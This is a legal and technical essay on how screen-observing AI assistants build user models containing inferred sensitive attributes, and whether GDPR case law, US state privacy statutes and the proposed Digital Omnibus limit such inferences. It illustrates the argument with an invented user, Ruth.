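# Sensitive inferences by screen-observing AI assistants: can data-protection law limit them?

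## What a screen-observing assistant records and infers

A screen-observing assistant is software that captures what is on a person's screen, without waiting for a request each time, and uses it to help that person. It might find a document from last week or draft a reply based on an earlier conversation. This requires a memory. In addition to a log of activity, the more ambitious designs store a user model, which is a set of statements about the person's habits, projects, preferences and worries. Some of these statements repeat what was on the screen, while others are conclusions the software drew. These conclusions can include inferred attributes, which are facts or guesses about a person that the person never supplied, such as an illness, a faith or a failing marriage.

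Europe's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs how organisations handle information about people. It has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a close copy after leaving the European Union. Two parts of it are especially relevant to user models: the rule that organisations use data only for stated purposes, and the doctrine that treats inferred attributes as protected data. Both are older than software that reads a whole screen, so it helps to know first what such software takes in and what it records.

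### The General User Model

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, May 2025) describes a research prototype, a "general user model" that learns about a person from anything the person does on a computer. The researchers tested it on the email of 18 people, then used it to build an assistant, Gumbo, which watched the screens of five people for five days. The model is made up of propositions, each a natural-language statement about the user with a confidence score between 0 and 1. While the first author was writing the paper, the system produced the proposition that the author was struggling with the technical evaluation, with a confidence score of 0.5.

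When the user types or uses the mouse, a component takes a screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text. The model transcribes what changed on the screen and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. Shaikh and colleagues call the result an observation and class it as a factual record, not an inference. That classification is a little too strong, because a model writes the description and can misread the screen. The system also accepts any other data that software can turn into text. The first author exported exercise logs and step counts from a phone and fed them in as plain files. The system returned the proposition that the author was prioritizing a paper deadline over routine exercise, with a score of 0.6.

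An audit step then decides whether an observation may go further. It applies contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. The audit module looks up what the user model already contains on the subject. A language model then determines whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data is involved, whom it concerns, who receives it, and whether it should go to the system at all. In the worked example, a professor types a banking password. The stored propositions include that he is careful with credentials and discusses money only with his spouse, so the language model determines that the data should not go to the system, and the module blocks the observation.

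The filter therefore relies on knowing a good deal about the person already; here it knows that the professor is married and what he keeps within the marriage. It also sits at the entrance. Its questions concern the data a user discloses, and no matching check follows once the system has drawn a conclusion from data that passed. (Even at the entrance it let through some material that participants objected to.)

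Observations that pass this check go to a second language model, which writes a rationale linking the observation to the user, then a proposition, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales. For example, a wedding invitation on the screen yields "User is invited to friend's wedding" at 1.0, because the invitation is visible, and the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit at 0.4, because that isn't written anywhere. The system stores each proposition with its reasoning, links to the observations behind it, and a decay score for how quickly it becomes outdated.

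Before filing a new proposition the system retrieves old ones that resemble it. It ranks them by shared wording and discounts each by age:

$$\tilde{r} = r \cdot e^{-2\alpha t}$$

Here $r$ is the original relevance, $\alpha$ the decay score and $t$ the age in days. A week-old proposition keeps about a quarter of its relevance with a decay score of 0.1, and about a thousandth with a score of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the scale. They give the slow-fading proposition "Author is a Ph.D. student" a score of 1.0, which in their formula would make it fade fastest. A further adjustment favours variety among the results, and a language model then labels each result identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition. Decay lowers a proposition's rank but does not delete it, and an application that queries the user model can switch decay off.

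In the last stage, revision, the system turns separate observations into claims about a person's traits. The model reads the old and new propositions together with their evidence and writes a replacement with a new confidence score. In the paper's example, the user model included a proposition that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new proposition, also scored 6, said that the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised version was "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 and a slower decay. Revision can also lower confidence, even to zero. The system keeps zero-confidence propositions for transparency but leaves them out of search results by default.

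Gumbo uses the propositions to decide when to speak up. For each possible suggestion it estimates the probability $p$ that the user would value it, the benefit $B$ of carrying it out, the cost $C_{FP}$ of a pointless interruption and the cost $C_{FN}$ of staying silent when help was welcome. It interrupts when

$$pB - (1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}$$

and it takes the costs and benefits from the user model too. Gumbo's suggestion of cheap suit rentals in Chicago drew on the wedding, on browsing that implied the user owned no formal clothes, and on bank-account checks that implied a tight budget. An inference can thus shape what the assistant does at a confidence of 0.5, whether or not the user ever looks at it. Users can look: a Memory page lists the propositions and lets them edit, add or delete.

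Shaikh and colleagues state that their design enforces no structure on the kinds of proposition the system can generate, so a proposition can be about anything. This is the main difference from earlier user models. A music service's profile, for example, has fields for artists and genres but none for "is losing her faith". A general user model can record any sentence the language model can compose, and the researchers instructed it to be accurate and truthful about the user. Participants judged most of the propositions they checked to be correct, including that one of them was unhappy with their job and that another might be under stress from unread email.

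Shaikh and colleagues argue that such a system should run on the user's own machine. In their studies, the models were too large for most personal computers, so they ran on servers that only the research team could access.

### What current products capture

The closest commercial product was Chronicle, a preview that OpenAI released for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle* page, the software took screen captures in the background, sent selected frames and the text in them to OpenAI's servers for summarising, and saved the resulting "memories" as text files on the user's Mac. While running, it deleted captures older than six hours. OpenAI did not offer it in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, and has since retired it.

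Its successor, Computer History, is the product that matters most for European law today. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give its launch date as 13 August 2026 and its release date in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK as 20 August. It logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, but takes no screenshots and records no sound. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe* explains that it also logs text and context that macOS exposes through its accessibility system, which screen readers for blind users rely on. OpenAI can fairly say that this does not capture the screen, but it limits what the assistant can learn less than it might seem, because most of what is revealing on a screen is text.

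The feature is off until the user turns it on. It leaves out private browsing, and the user chooses which apps and sites it draws on. The event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours. The app sends them to OpenAI to build summaries, and OpenAI says it doesn't keep the files afterwards or train on them. The memories remain on the Mac as unencrypted text until the user deletes them. If a memory is used in a later chat, OpenAI may use that chat to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

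One of these files shows how far the practice has moved towards modelling the user. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* reports a new entry every ten minutes and shows one of almost 700 words. That entry has a section headed "Important non-obvious context about the user", which lists file names, an image uploader, a colleague with whom the reviewer had briefly exchanged messages, and a guess that a visit to the settings page was "likely related" to the article in progress. None of this was sensitive, but the reviewer had spent the morning working on an article about the feature, and the same heading could equally cover sensitive material.

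Microsoft's Recall, for Windows, records more but infers less. When Microsoft announced it in May 2024, it planned for Recall to save a snapshot of the active screen every few seconds unless the user opted out. *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows' incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the British and Irish data-protection authorities asked questions within days. Microsoft later redesigned Recall, but in August 2026 Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* still described its core as searchable snapshots that stay on the PC. Neither article mentions a written list of conclusions about the user, so Recall resembles only the first stage of the general user model.

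Some similar tools are not screen-observing assistants in the sense used here because they collect content only when the user acts. Microsoft is testing Project Pantheon, a memory app that holds only what the user chooses to save, according to Huculak (2026) in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* covers ChatGPT's Appshots alongside Computer History, but Appshots attach one window to one chat when the user presses a key combination.

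Meta's Muse, a personal agent that runs on a dedicated virtual computer in Meta's cloud, gets much of the same information by reading the services a person connects to it. According to tbreak, these can include email, calendars, shopping, and health and fitness apps. Nothing in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) suggests that Muse watches the screen, but it builds a lasting memory, makes suggestions unprompted, and acts on details the person mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out party invitations. A dietary restriction can point to a religion or an illness, and those friends have not agreed to Muse storing it. Muse launched in the United States in September 2026 and had reached the UK by late November.

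ChatGPT now combines screen observation with access to connected accounts. Besides Computer History, OpenAI's release notes for August to October 2026 list connections to Apple Messages, iCloud mail and calendars, health records and, in the United States, bank accounts. Connected accounts give an assistant detailed information going back years, but only from what the person has linked. An assistant that watches the screen can see anything that appears there, including sites nobody would think of linking.

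### The legal terms

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and bears most of the legal duties. For a company's cloud service, the controller will usually be the company. The UK regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta is responsible for making its products comply, though it did not use the word "controller". It is less obvious who the controller is when somebody runs a user model at home on their own computer.

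Three principles govern what a controller may do with personal data. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Under storage limitation, it may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Minimisation and storage limitation are both judged against the purpose, so a vague purpose weakens all three principles.

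Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to special category data. These are data that reveal someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophical convictions, or that they belong to a trade union. Genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation also count. Processing them is unlawful unless one of the Article's exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The categories do not include relationship status, debt or unhappiness at work. A note that somebody is getting divorced is therefore personal data but not special category data, unless it also reveals something in one of the categories. For example, a partner's name in the note may reveal sexual orientation.

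Lawyers and regulators also sort data by source. Supplied data are what a person knowingly provides, such as a date of birth on a form. Observed data are what a system records about the person's behaviour, such as the pages they opened. Inferred data are what someone derives from the other two. The general user model's observations and propositions roughly correspond to observed and inferred data, although a proposition scored 1.0 may only restate what was on the screen.

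### One evening on one screen

Suppose Ruth spends an evening at her laptop while an assistant built like the general user model runs. Four things appear on the screen. The propositions and scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the wedding invitation and the suit.

| What crosses the screen | What the assistant writes | Kind of attribute |
|---|---|---|
| An online pharmacy's page on sertraline, an antidepressant. Ruth reads the side effects and closes it. | Ruth is taking or considering an antidepressant (0.5) | Health: special category |
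| A calendar entry: "Dr Okafor, Thurs 6 pm, 50 min" | Ruth has started seeing a therapist (0.4) | Health: special category |
| A message thread in which Daniel says he will stay at his sister's another week and they can talk about the flat on Sunday | Ruth and Daniel are separating (0.6) | Relationship: personal data only |
| A church's donation form for an appeal to help asylum seekers. Ruth gives £20. | Ruth is a practising Christian (0.5); Ruth favours a more generous asylum policy (0.5) | Religious belief and political opinion: special category |

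When Ruth gave the church her name and the £20, the assistant observed this information rather than receiving it from her. It also observed the calendar entry, which she typed for her own use. Almost all of the assistant's data is observed or inferred, even when Ruth knowingly gave the underlying fact to somebody else.

Later that night, the revision stage compares the propositions and writes a new one: "Ruth is depressed after the breakdown of her relationship" (0.7). No page or message contained that sentence. It is a statement about her health, but it is based partly on a message thread that contained nothing about health.

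The inference may also be entirely wrong. Ruth may have looked up the drug for her brother. Dr Okafor could be supervising her dissertation, Daniel could be a flatmate, and the donation could be a favour to a colleague who was fundraising. If the inference is right, the user model now also contains a fact about Daniel, who never installed the assistant.

### Four views

Legal scholars, regulators and engineers hold four broad views on whether purpose limitation and the doctrine on inferred data can together limit what the assistant concludes about Ruth and how long it keeps the conclusion.

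On the first view, existing law already covers the case, because a statement about Ruth's health is health data whether she typed it or the assistant inferred it.

According to the second view, data-protection law regulates the collection of data but places few limits on what a controller infers from them. An assistant that may lawfully read the screen would therefore face few legal limits on what it infers about the user from the pharmacy page.

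According to the third, lists of sensitive categories are the wrong tool because almost any piece of data can reveal almost anything. On this view, the limit should depend on the context the information came from, how it is used and the harm that use can cause.

The fourth is that engineering can solve most of the problem by keeping the user model on Ruth's own machine, where she can read, correct and erase it.

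## The view that existing law already covers inferred attributes

People who hold this view start from the wording of the GDPR. Neither its definition of personal data nor Article 9 excludes information that is inferred or wrong. So when an assistant writes "Ruth has started seeing a therapist", it has created new health data about Ruth, and the controller needs one of the Article 9 exceptions to keep it. They conclude that regulators only need to apply the existing text, without new legislation.

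Europe's data-protection authorities read the law this way early on. In joint guidelines on profiling, revised in February 2018, they warned that controllers can create special category data by combining data that are harmless on their own. Their example was a shop that infers a customer's health by matching food purchases with data on the quality and energy content of the food.

Guidelines don't bind courts, though, and the view now rests mainly on three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. In each case, a national court asked the CJEU how to interpret the law and then had to apply the answer to the facts. CJEU rulings made after the end of 2020, including these three, don't bind British courts, but British judges may take them into account.

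### A partner's name

Lithuania requires people in public service to declare their private interests, to guard against corruption. A man identified in court papers as OT, who ran an environmental organisation that received public money, did not file a declaration. In February 2018 the country's Chief Official Ethics Commission found that he had broken the law, and he sued. The form asked for the name and employer of his spouse, cohabitee or partner, and the commission would have published most of the answers on its website. The court in Vilnius noted that a partner's name can reveal that someone lives with a person of the same sex, and asked whether publishing such data would count as processing special category data.

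Under the CJEU's ruling in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), existing law covers inferred attributes. The judges accepted that the data on the declaration of interests were not sensitive in themselves, but held that they qualified for protection because someone could infer a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name by comparison or deduction.

Article 9 refers to data "revealing" opinions or beliefs but to data "concerning" health or sexuality. The court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule, had pointed out that data can "reveal" something indirectly, while "concerning" seems to call for a closer link. If that difference mattered, the law would protect inferred politics and religion but not inferred health and sexuality. The judges rejected this result, noting that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal",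 so the drafters can't have meant the two words to mark a boundary. They added that the law is meant to ensure a high level of protection, which leaving out indirect disclosure would defeat.

For Ruth, the judgment changes one row of the earlier table. "Ruth and Daniel are separating" looked like relationship data, outside Article 9. But the sentence implies that Ruth's partner is a man, which indicates something about her sexual orientation, and the court did not limit its answer to same-sex couples. Somewhat oddly, Article 9 probably protects the sentence because of what the names imply, while the separation adds nothing to its protection, though Ruth may mind its disclosure far more.

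In another part of the judgment, on whether Lithuania could justify publishing so much, the court observed that combining the published data can produce a particularly detailed picture of a person's private life, which makes the intrusion more serious. The general user model's revision stage is designed to combine data in this way.

Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* described the ruling as a very broad reading of the GDPR with significant consequences for organisations. One could still try to limit the ruling to its facts, since Lithuania was publishing the data online, but the next case involved no publication.

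### Visits to websites, and mixed data

Meta used cookies and embedded tools such as the Like button to collect data on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps. It linked the data to their Facebook accounts and used them for purposes including personalised advertising. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled against this in February 2019, and the dispute reached the CJEU. Some of the websites related to Article 9 categories, as a political party's site would. The German court asked whether collecting a record of visits to such sites and linking it to a user's account was itself processing of special category data.

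In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that processing counts as processing of special-category data under the GDPR wherever it allows information in one of those categories to be revealed, about the user or anyone else. Visiting a website can in some cases be enough, even if the user types nothing, but the national court has to check whether the data "actually allow" the inference.

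The CJEU also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller was trying to obtain it. If Ruth looked up sertraline for her brother, the inference that she may be taking an antidepressant is false, but the company can't use that as a defence. It also can't argue that it built a tool for finding documents and never wanted to know about anybody's health.

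The prohibition can also cover ordinary data. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data "en bloc" and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Read literally, this rule could make an entire screenshot unlawful because it shows a pharmacy page next to a half-finished spreadsheet.

Most screen capture seems to meet the condition about separation, though a vendor would reply that its product does separate sensitive data from the rest. Computer History's settings sort by app or site, but Ruth reached the pharmacy in an ordinary browser window. The general user model's audit step looks at content, but only after a vision-language model has transcribed the screenshot, so the data has already been collected. However, the judges were ruling on a social network's tracking, and a court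 might be reluctant to apply the rule to a tool that the user switched on for her own benefit.

The court also interpreted narrowly Article 9's exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The judges said that a person who visits a site doesn't intend to tell the public about it, and at most expects the site's operator to know. Entering information or pressing a button counts as making the data public only if the person has clearly chosen, with full knowledge of the settings, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Sending the form therefore does not by itself make Ruth's donation to the church's appeal public.

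### Orders from a pharmacy

The third case began as a dispute between two German pharmacists. One of them had sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon since 2017 under the name Lindenapotheke. The other, a competitor, sued under unfair-competition law, arguing that the shop handled health data without customers' consent. Customers had entered only their name, delivery address and the details of the product.

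In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that customers' medicine orders are health data because an order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. This applies even where it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. (A later section discusses how probable an inference must be.) The CJEU also refused to distinguish between prescription and non-prescription medicines, or between one medicine and another. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had been unsure that the orders were health data, because people buy cough syrup and painkillers for their families. According to LexBlog, the Advocate General thought that nobody could deduce a customer's health from the orders with sufficient probability.

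If the medicine is for somebody else, the order may be health data about that person. The court's examples were a parcel sent to another person's home and a note in the order that mentions a family member. So if Ruth's messages show that her brother has been ill, the pharmacy page may reveal something about him, and the inference that was mistaken about Ruth becomes correct when applied to her brother, even though he never used the laptop.

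Ruth read a page and closed it without ordering anything. That is weaker evidence than a purchase, and *Meta Platforms* is the closer precedent for it. Her calendar entry is stronger evidence. The GDPR's definition of health data includes the provision of health care services, so it covers an appointment with a therapist, if Dr Okafor is one.

The court also held that the GDPR does not stop countries from letting competitors sue over breaches of it. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a commentary on the case, describes the ruling as a noteworthy advance that fits the court's long-standing support for people's data rights.

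### What the controller must then do

If a sentence counts as health data, the assistant may keep it only under one of the exceptions in Article 9, which the court reads strictly. Contractual necessity and legitimate interest, two of the grounds on which companies most often process ordinary data, are not among those exceptions. In practice, a company that offers a consumer assistant can rely only on explicit consent.

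In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU said that such consent requires the specific characteristics and purposes of the processing to be explained to the person accurately, comprehensively and in an easily understood form. According to its press release on the case (CJEU, 2024), the seller must inform customers and then ask for their consent. A pharmacy can do this in a paragraph, because it knows what it sells and why it needs the address. This is much harder for the maker of an assistant that can write any sentence about its user. Ruth can tell from a switch labelled "remember my activity" that the software will keep a record, but not that the record may come to include a guess that she is depressed.

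For a conclusion outside Article 9, such as that Ruth is short of money, the controller needs only one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6. Defenders of the first view say that these grounds have limits too, and *Meta Platforms* supports this point. The CJEU held that a company may rely on its contract with the user only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose, not merely useful. Personalised content on Facebook appeared to fail that test, because Meta could offer a social network without it.

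The maker of an assistant has a better argument than Meta had, since a memory of the user's work is a large part of what it sells. But an assistant can remember where Ruth saved a document without inferring anything about her finances. The court also said that a company relying on its legitimate interests must respect what people reasonably expect and must use less intrusive means where these work as well. It added that tracking most of what people do online may make them feel that their private lives are continuously monitored. An assistant that observes the screen collects more than Facebook's cookies did, although Ruth knows that it is there.

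### American statutes that name derived data

The CJEU interpreted EU data-protection law to cover inferences. Some American states mention inferences explicitly in their statutes, which leaves less room to dispute whether they are covered. The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, so coverage there depends on where a person lives.

California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies to larger businesses and to companies that trade in data, lists inferences in its definition of personal information. An inference qualifies if a business draws it from other personal information to create a profile of the consumer's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes, abilities or similar characteristics. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that consumers may see internally generated inferences that meet this definition, whether the business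 started from the consumer's own data, public records or a purchased file. A business may withhold an inference that is a trade secret, but it has to prove that it is one. Such opinions don't bind courts, though California judges usually give them weight.

A user model easily meets both conditions, because the assistant derives the model's propositions from personal information and uses them only to build a profile of the user. California's legislature went further in 2024 and amended the definition to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

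The Act protects sensitive information less strongly than Article 9 does. It bans nothing outright, but consumers may tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information to what an average person would expect from the service, plus some listed purposes such as security. This right does not cover sensitive information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer".

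California's test depends on the purpose of the processing, whereas the controller's aim was irrelevant in *Meta Platforms*. A program that only stores searchable snapshots could plausibly claim the exception even if half of them show medical pages, but a program that writes propositions about its user could not, because it works by inferring characteristics. The test therefore distinguishes these products rather well. It leaves a gap when a company stores snapshots now and starts to infer from them later, since the right to limit would begin to apply only once the purpose had changed.

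The categories also differ. California counts the contents of a person's messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, so the thread between Ruth and Daniel would qualify without any inference about sexual orientation. Political opinions are not on California's list, so the proposition about asylum policy would be ordinary personal information. The legislature can also exclude inferences when it wants to, as it did in 2024 when it added neural data to the list but left out anything inferred from non-neural information.

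Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) is narrower in subject but much stricter. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes data that a business derives or extrapolates from non-health information, such as by algorithms or machine learning, to associate the person with a health condition. The Attorney General's guidance gives the example of a retailer that calculated a "pregnancy prediction score" from customers' shopping.

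The Act's definition of "collect" includes the words "infer" and "derive". Under Washington's law, an assistant therefore collects health data when it infers that Ruth is seeing a therapist, even if it read the calendar lawfully. The company needs her consent unless the inference is necessary for a service she asked for. European lawyers have to argue that inference counts as collection, which Washington's Act states in its definitions. However, the Act doesn't protect information about Ruth's religion or politics unless these reveal something about her health.

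The rules under Colorado's privacy act come closest to a limit on keeping inferences. They define "sensitive data inferences", which cover health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things, and normally require consent for them. A business may go without consent only for people over 13, and only if the purpose is obvious from the context, the business does not share the inferences or use them for anything else, and it deletes them within 24 hours. A user model designed to keep such inferences about Ruth for months could not meet the deletion deadline.

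### The attempt to narrow Article 9

Legislators can remove whatever protection existing law gives inferred attributes, and in late 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, considered asking them to remove some of it. A draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, leaked in early November 2025. It would have restricted most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a protected attribute of a specific person. Data that reveal the attribute only after comparison or deduction would have lost this special protection but kept the GDPR's ordinary protection. The change would have reversed all three judgments on whether Article 9 covers inferred attributes.

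Under the draft, Ruth's pharmacy page would no longer have counted as sensitive data, and the partner's name probably wouldn't have either. The draft's effect on the stored proposition is less clear. "Ruth is depressed after the breakdown of her relationship" reveals her health about as directly as a sentence can, even though a machine inferred it. A company would have argued that the drafters meant to exclude inferences, and a court would have had to choose between the draft's wording and the drafters' aim.

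The question didn't arise, because the Commission dropped the change before it published the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The published proposal would instead add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for processing in the development and operation of AI systems and models. To rely on it, the controller must take measures to avoid collecting special category data and must remove any that it finds in its datasets or in the model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller must at least keep the data from being used to produce outputs or from reaching third parties. A recital rules the exception out where the purpose of the processing requires the sensitive data.

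The word "operation" in Article 9(2)(k) would bring a running assistant within the exception, which alarmed some privacy advocates. But the conditions suit sensitive material that a company collects by accident. An assistant that stores a proposition about Ruth's mood to time its suggestions is using that proposition to produce outputs, which the company would have to prevent. The exception would mostly relax the rule on mixed data. A company could capture a pharmacy page incidentally if it tried to avoid such pages and removed what it noticed. The exception would provide little legal basis for a user model that keeps health propositions on purpose.

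The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data in Article 4, so that information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person. This matters a great deal for data brokers and researchers who handle coded records, but less for an assistant that runs under its user's name. Even so, a company might have tried to argue that activity files without account details were no longer personal data in its hands.

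The member states refused that change in the common position they settled on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition, added text on pseudonymised data, and had opposed the Commission's version since February. Europe's data-protection authorities had opposed it too. On sensitive data, the member states accepted an exception for AI training in principle and added safeguards. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), criticised the result, writing that it makes most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection.

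None of this is law yet, and Article 9 still has the wording that the CJEU interpreted. The member states can't start negotiating a final text until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done when they announced theirs. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. On 17 November 2026, a report in netzpolitik.org's series *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned.

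### If almost everything is sensitive

The obvious objection to the court's reading is that it sets no clear limit on what counts as special category data. Someone could infer ethnic origin from a surname, religion from a standing order for halal meat, something about health from a gym membership, and politics from a newspaper subscription. If a controller processes special category data whenever somebody could infer a protected attribute, then nearly every customer database is full of it, and a prohibition that the drafters meant for hospital files and party membership lists applies to grocers. Companies can't obey such a rule, so they either ignore it or put a consent box in front of everything, and neither helps anyone.

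Lawyers complained about this after each judgment. *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* objected that the court had given little guidance on which visits count. In a passage that JD Supra quotes, Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General in that case, doubted that anyone could always distinguish people who belong to a category from people who are merely curious about it, or that the distinction mattered. His test was whether the data make it possible to profile users by the protected categories. This is narrower than the test the judges adopted, but a user model would still meet it.

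The court has since shown that its reading has limits. Austria's anti-doping bodies publish the names of banned athletes, with the sport, the violation and the length of the ban. Four athletes argued that this was health data. In July 2026 the CJEU's *NADA Austria and Others* (2026) applied the *Lindenapotheke* test and held that, in principle, it was not. A ban alone reveals nothing about an athlete's health, and even the name of the banned substance is generally insufficient. It becomes health data only when, combined with other information about the athlete, it allows a conclusion about a condition, for example where an athlete takes a prohibited drug for an illness without having applied for the medical exemption.

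This seems to conflict with *Lindenapotheke*, where a product and a name were enough to count as health data. The best explanation is probably that people usually buy medicine to treat something, while doped athletes usually take a substance to win, so the same kind of fact supports a conclusion about health in one setting and not in the other. If so, the test depends on what the evidence supports, and a grocer's database would mostly fall outside the rules on sensitive data, as perhaps would a single glance at a pharmacy page. The page no longer falls outside them when Ruth's assistant reads it alongside the calendar entry and the message thread, because it is then "combined with other information".

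The objection about breadth concerns data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. It has little force against the propositions in a user model, because the software has already made the deduction and recorded it. Even someone who thinks the CJEU went much too far in its ruling on the partner's name can agree that the sentence "Ruth is a practising Christian" is data revealing a religious belief. The objection is serious for raw captures, where the mixed-data rule could bring a whole evening's screen content under the restrictions on sensitive data because of one page.

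The reply works less well for people other than the user. Ruth can give explicit consent for herself, but consent under Article 9 must come from the person the data describe, and nobody has asked Daniel. If the message thread reveals his sexual orientation, or his own trouble with depression, no exception obviously fits a commercial service that stores the fact in someone else's profile. Read literally, the case law would require the company to stop its assistant from recording such facts about anyone who appears on a user's screen. Supporters of the first view can accept that consequence, and some would welcome it, but it means that existing law covers the case by forbidding much of what these products now do.

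## The view that the law polices collection and leaves inference largely free

Some legal scholars think that European law regulates what data a company collects but hardly regulates what it infers, and they want the law changed. Some philosophers would defend leaving inference unregulated, because they think that anyone who has properly learned something should be free to draw conclusions from it.

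In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the GDPR gives people a good deal of control over how companies collect and process their data, but argue that people have very little control over how companies evaluate them. People's rights to see, correct and delete personal data, and to object to its processing, are all weaker, they argue, when the data are inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. They exempt special category data from much of this criticism, because a company that infers something about someone's health or religion can't weigh its own legitimate interests against that person's. The criticism is therefore strongest for ordinary inferences such as "User is unhappy with their job".

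Wachter and Mittelstadt trace the law's weak control over inferences to the CJEU, which held in a series of cases that data-protection law does not exist to check whether decisions about people are accurate. Anyone who disputes an assessment has to use the procedure for that kind of assessment, such as an immigration appeal. Public bodies usually have such a procedure, but companies often don't, and none exists for user models.

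### An asylum file and an exam script

A Dutch immigration officer who handles a residence permit application writes an internal memo called a minute. It records the applicant's name, nationality, religion and statements, followed by a legal analysis that may discuss whether the applicant is telling the truth. Applicants could get the minute on request until July 2009, when the minister ended the practice, partly because of the workload and partly because officials had begun to record less of their internal discussion. Three applicants went to court. One, M, had received a permit but no reasons, and a Dutch court thought the minute might show why M did not count as a refugee.

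In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU held that the facts about an applicant in the minute were personal data. The legal analysis might contain such facts, but it was not itself personal data. According to the Asylum Law Database's summary, the judges reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check their data and have mistakes corrected, and that an applicant can't correct a legal analysis in that way. The judges added that a full, intelligible summary of the personal data was enough, so the applicants had no right to the document. The blog EU Law Analysis (2014) found the court's treatment of the data-protection issues "not very convincing". The order of the reasoning is odd, because the judges began with a right that didn't suit the material and concluded that the material fell outside the law.

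Advocate General Sharpston had suggested that calling someone "obese" may state a fact about them in subjective terms, but that the reasoning that leads to the word is not a fact about them. The general user model stores both conclusions about the user and the reasoning behind them. Under her distinction, a user could demand access to the proposition "User is unhappy with their job" but not to its rationale, except for any facts about the user that the rationale repeats.

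Three years later, in December 2017, the CJEU decided differently in the case of Peter Nowak, who had used data-protection law to request his marked script from a professional exam. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. The definition covers opinions and assessments if they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The judges added that data can be personal even if a data-protection right might apply to them awkwardly. That is hard to reconcile with *YS*. Wachter, in *Data protection in the age of Big Data* (2019), calls the case law inconsistent, and the Advocate General in *Nowak* noticed the tension but declined to resolve it.

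However, the judges said that the scope of Nowak's right to correct the data depended on why it was collected. A candidate can't use the right to improve his answers after the exam, but he can complain if the examiners mixed up two scripts or lost a page, or if the comments fail to record what the examiner thought. In the Advocate General's view, comments that faithfully record the examiner's opinion are not wrong, even if the opinion is unjustified.

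Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that *Nowak* brought inferences within the definition of personal data but gave people little power over them. The court's examples support this conclusion, but one passage fits it less well. The judges wrote that the examiner's comments, like the answers, can be checked for accuracy and may be subject to rectification or erasure. Wachter and Mittelstadt quote this passage in a footnote, but they seem to overstate their case when they call it "inconceivable" that the right to rectification extends to the comments themselves.

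Exam candidates and loan applicants ask somebody to judge them, and the judgment would be worthless if they could rewrite it. Wachter and Mittelstadt allow that courts might go further where the relationship is not adversarial, and an assistant that is supposed to help its user looks like such a case. A bank has good reason to keep its own opinion of a borrower, but it's difficult to see why an assistant's maker would insist that a user is unhappy at work, unless it also wants to use that inference for something else, such as advertising.

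### The rights over one proposition

Suppose a company runs Ruth's assistant as a cloud service. After she complains to a friend and spends an evening on a recruitment site, the assistant stores "User is unhappy with their job" with a score of 0.6.

The company probably doesn't have to tell Ruth about this memory. The GDPR requires notice when a controller collects data from the person (Article 13) or obtains it from someone else (Article 14). Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that data the controller creates itself fits neither description. A privacy policy may explain in general terms that the assistant builds memories, but Ruth would learn about this one only by looking.

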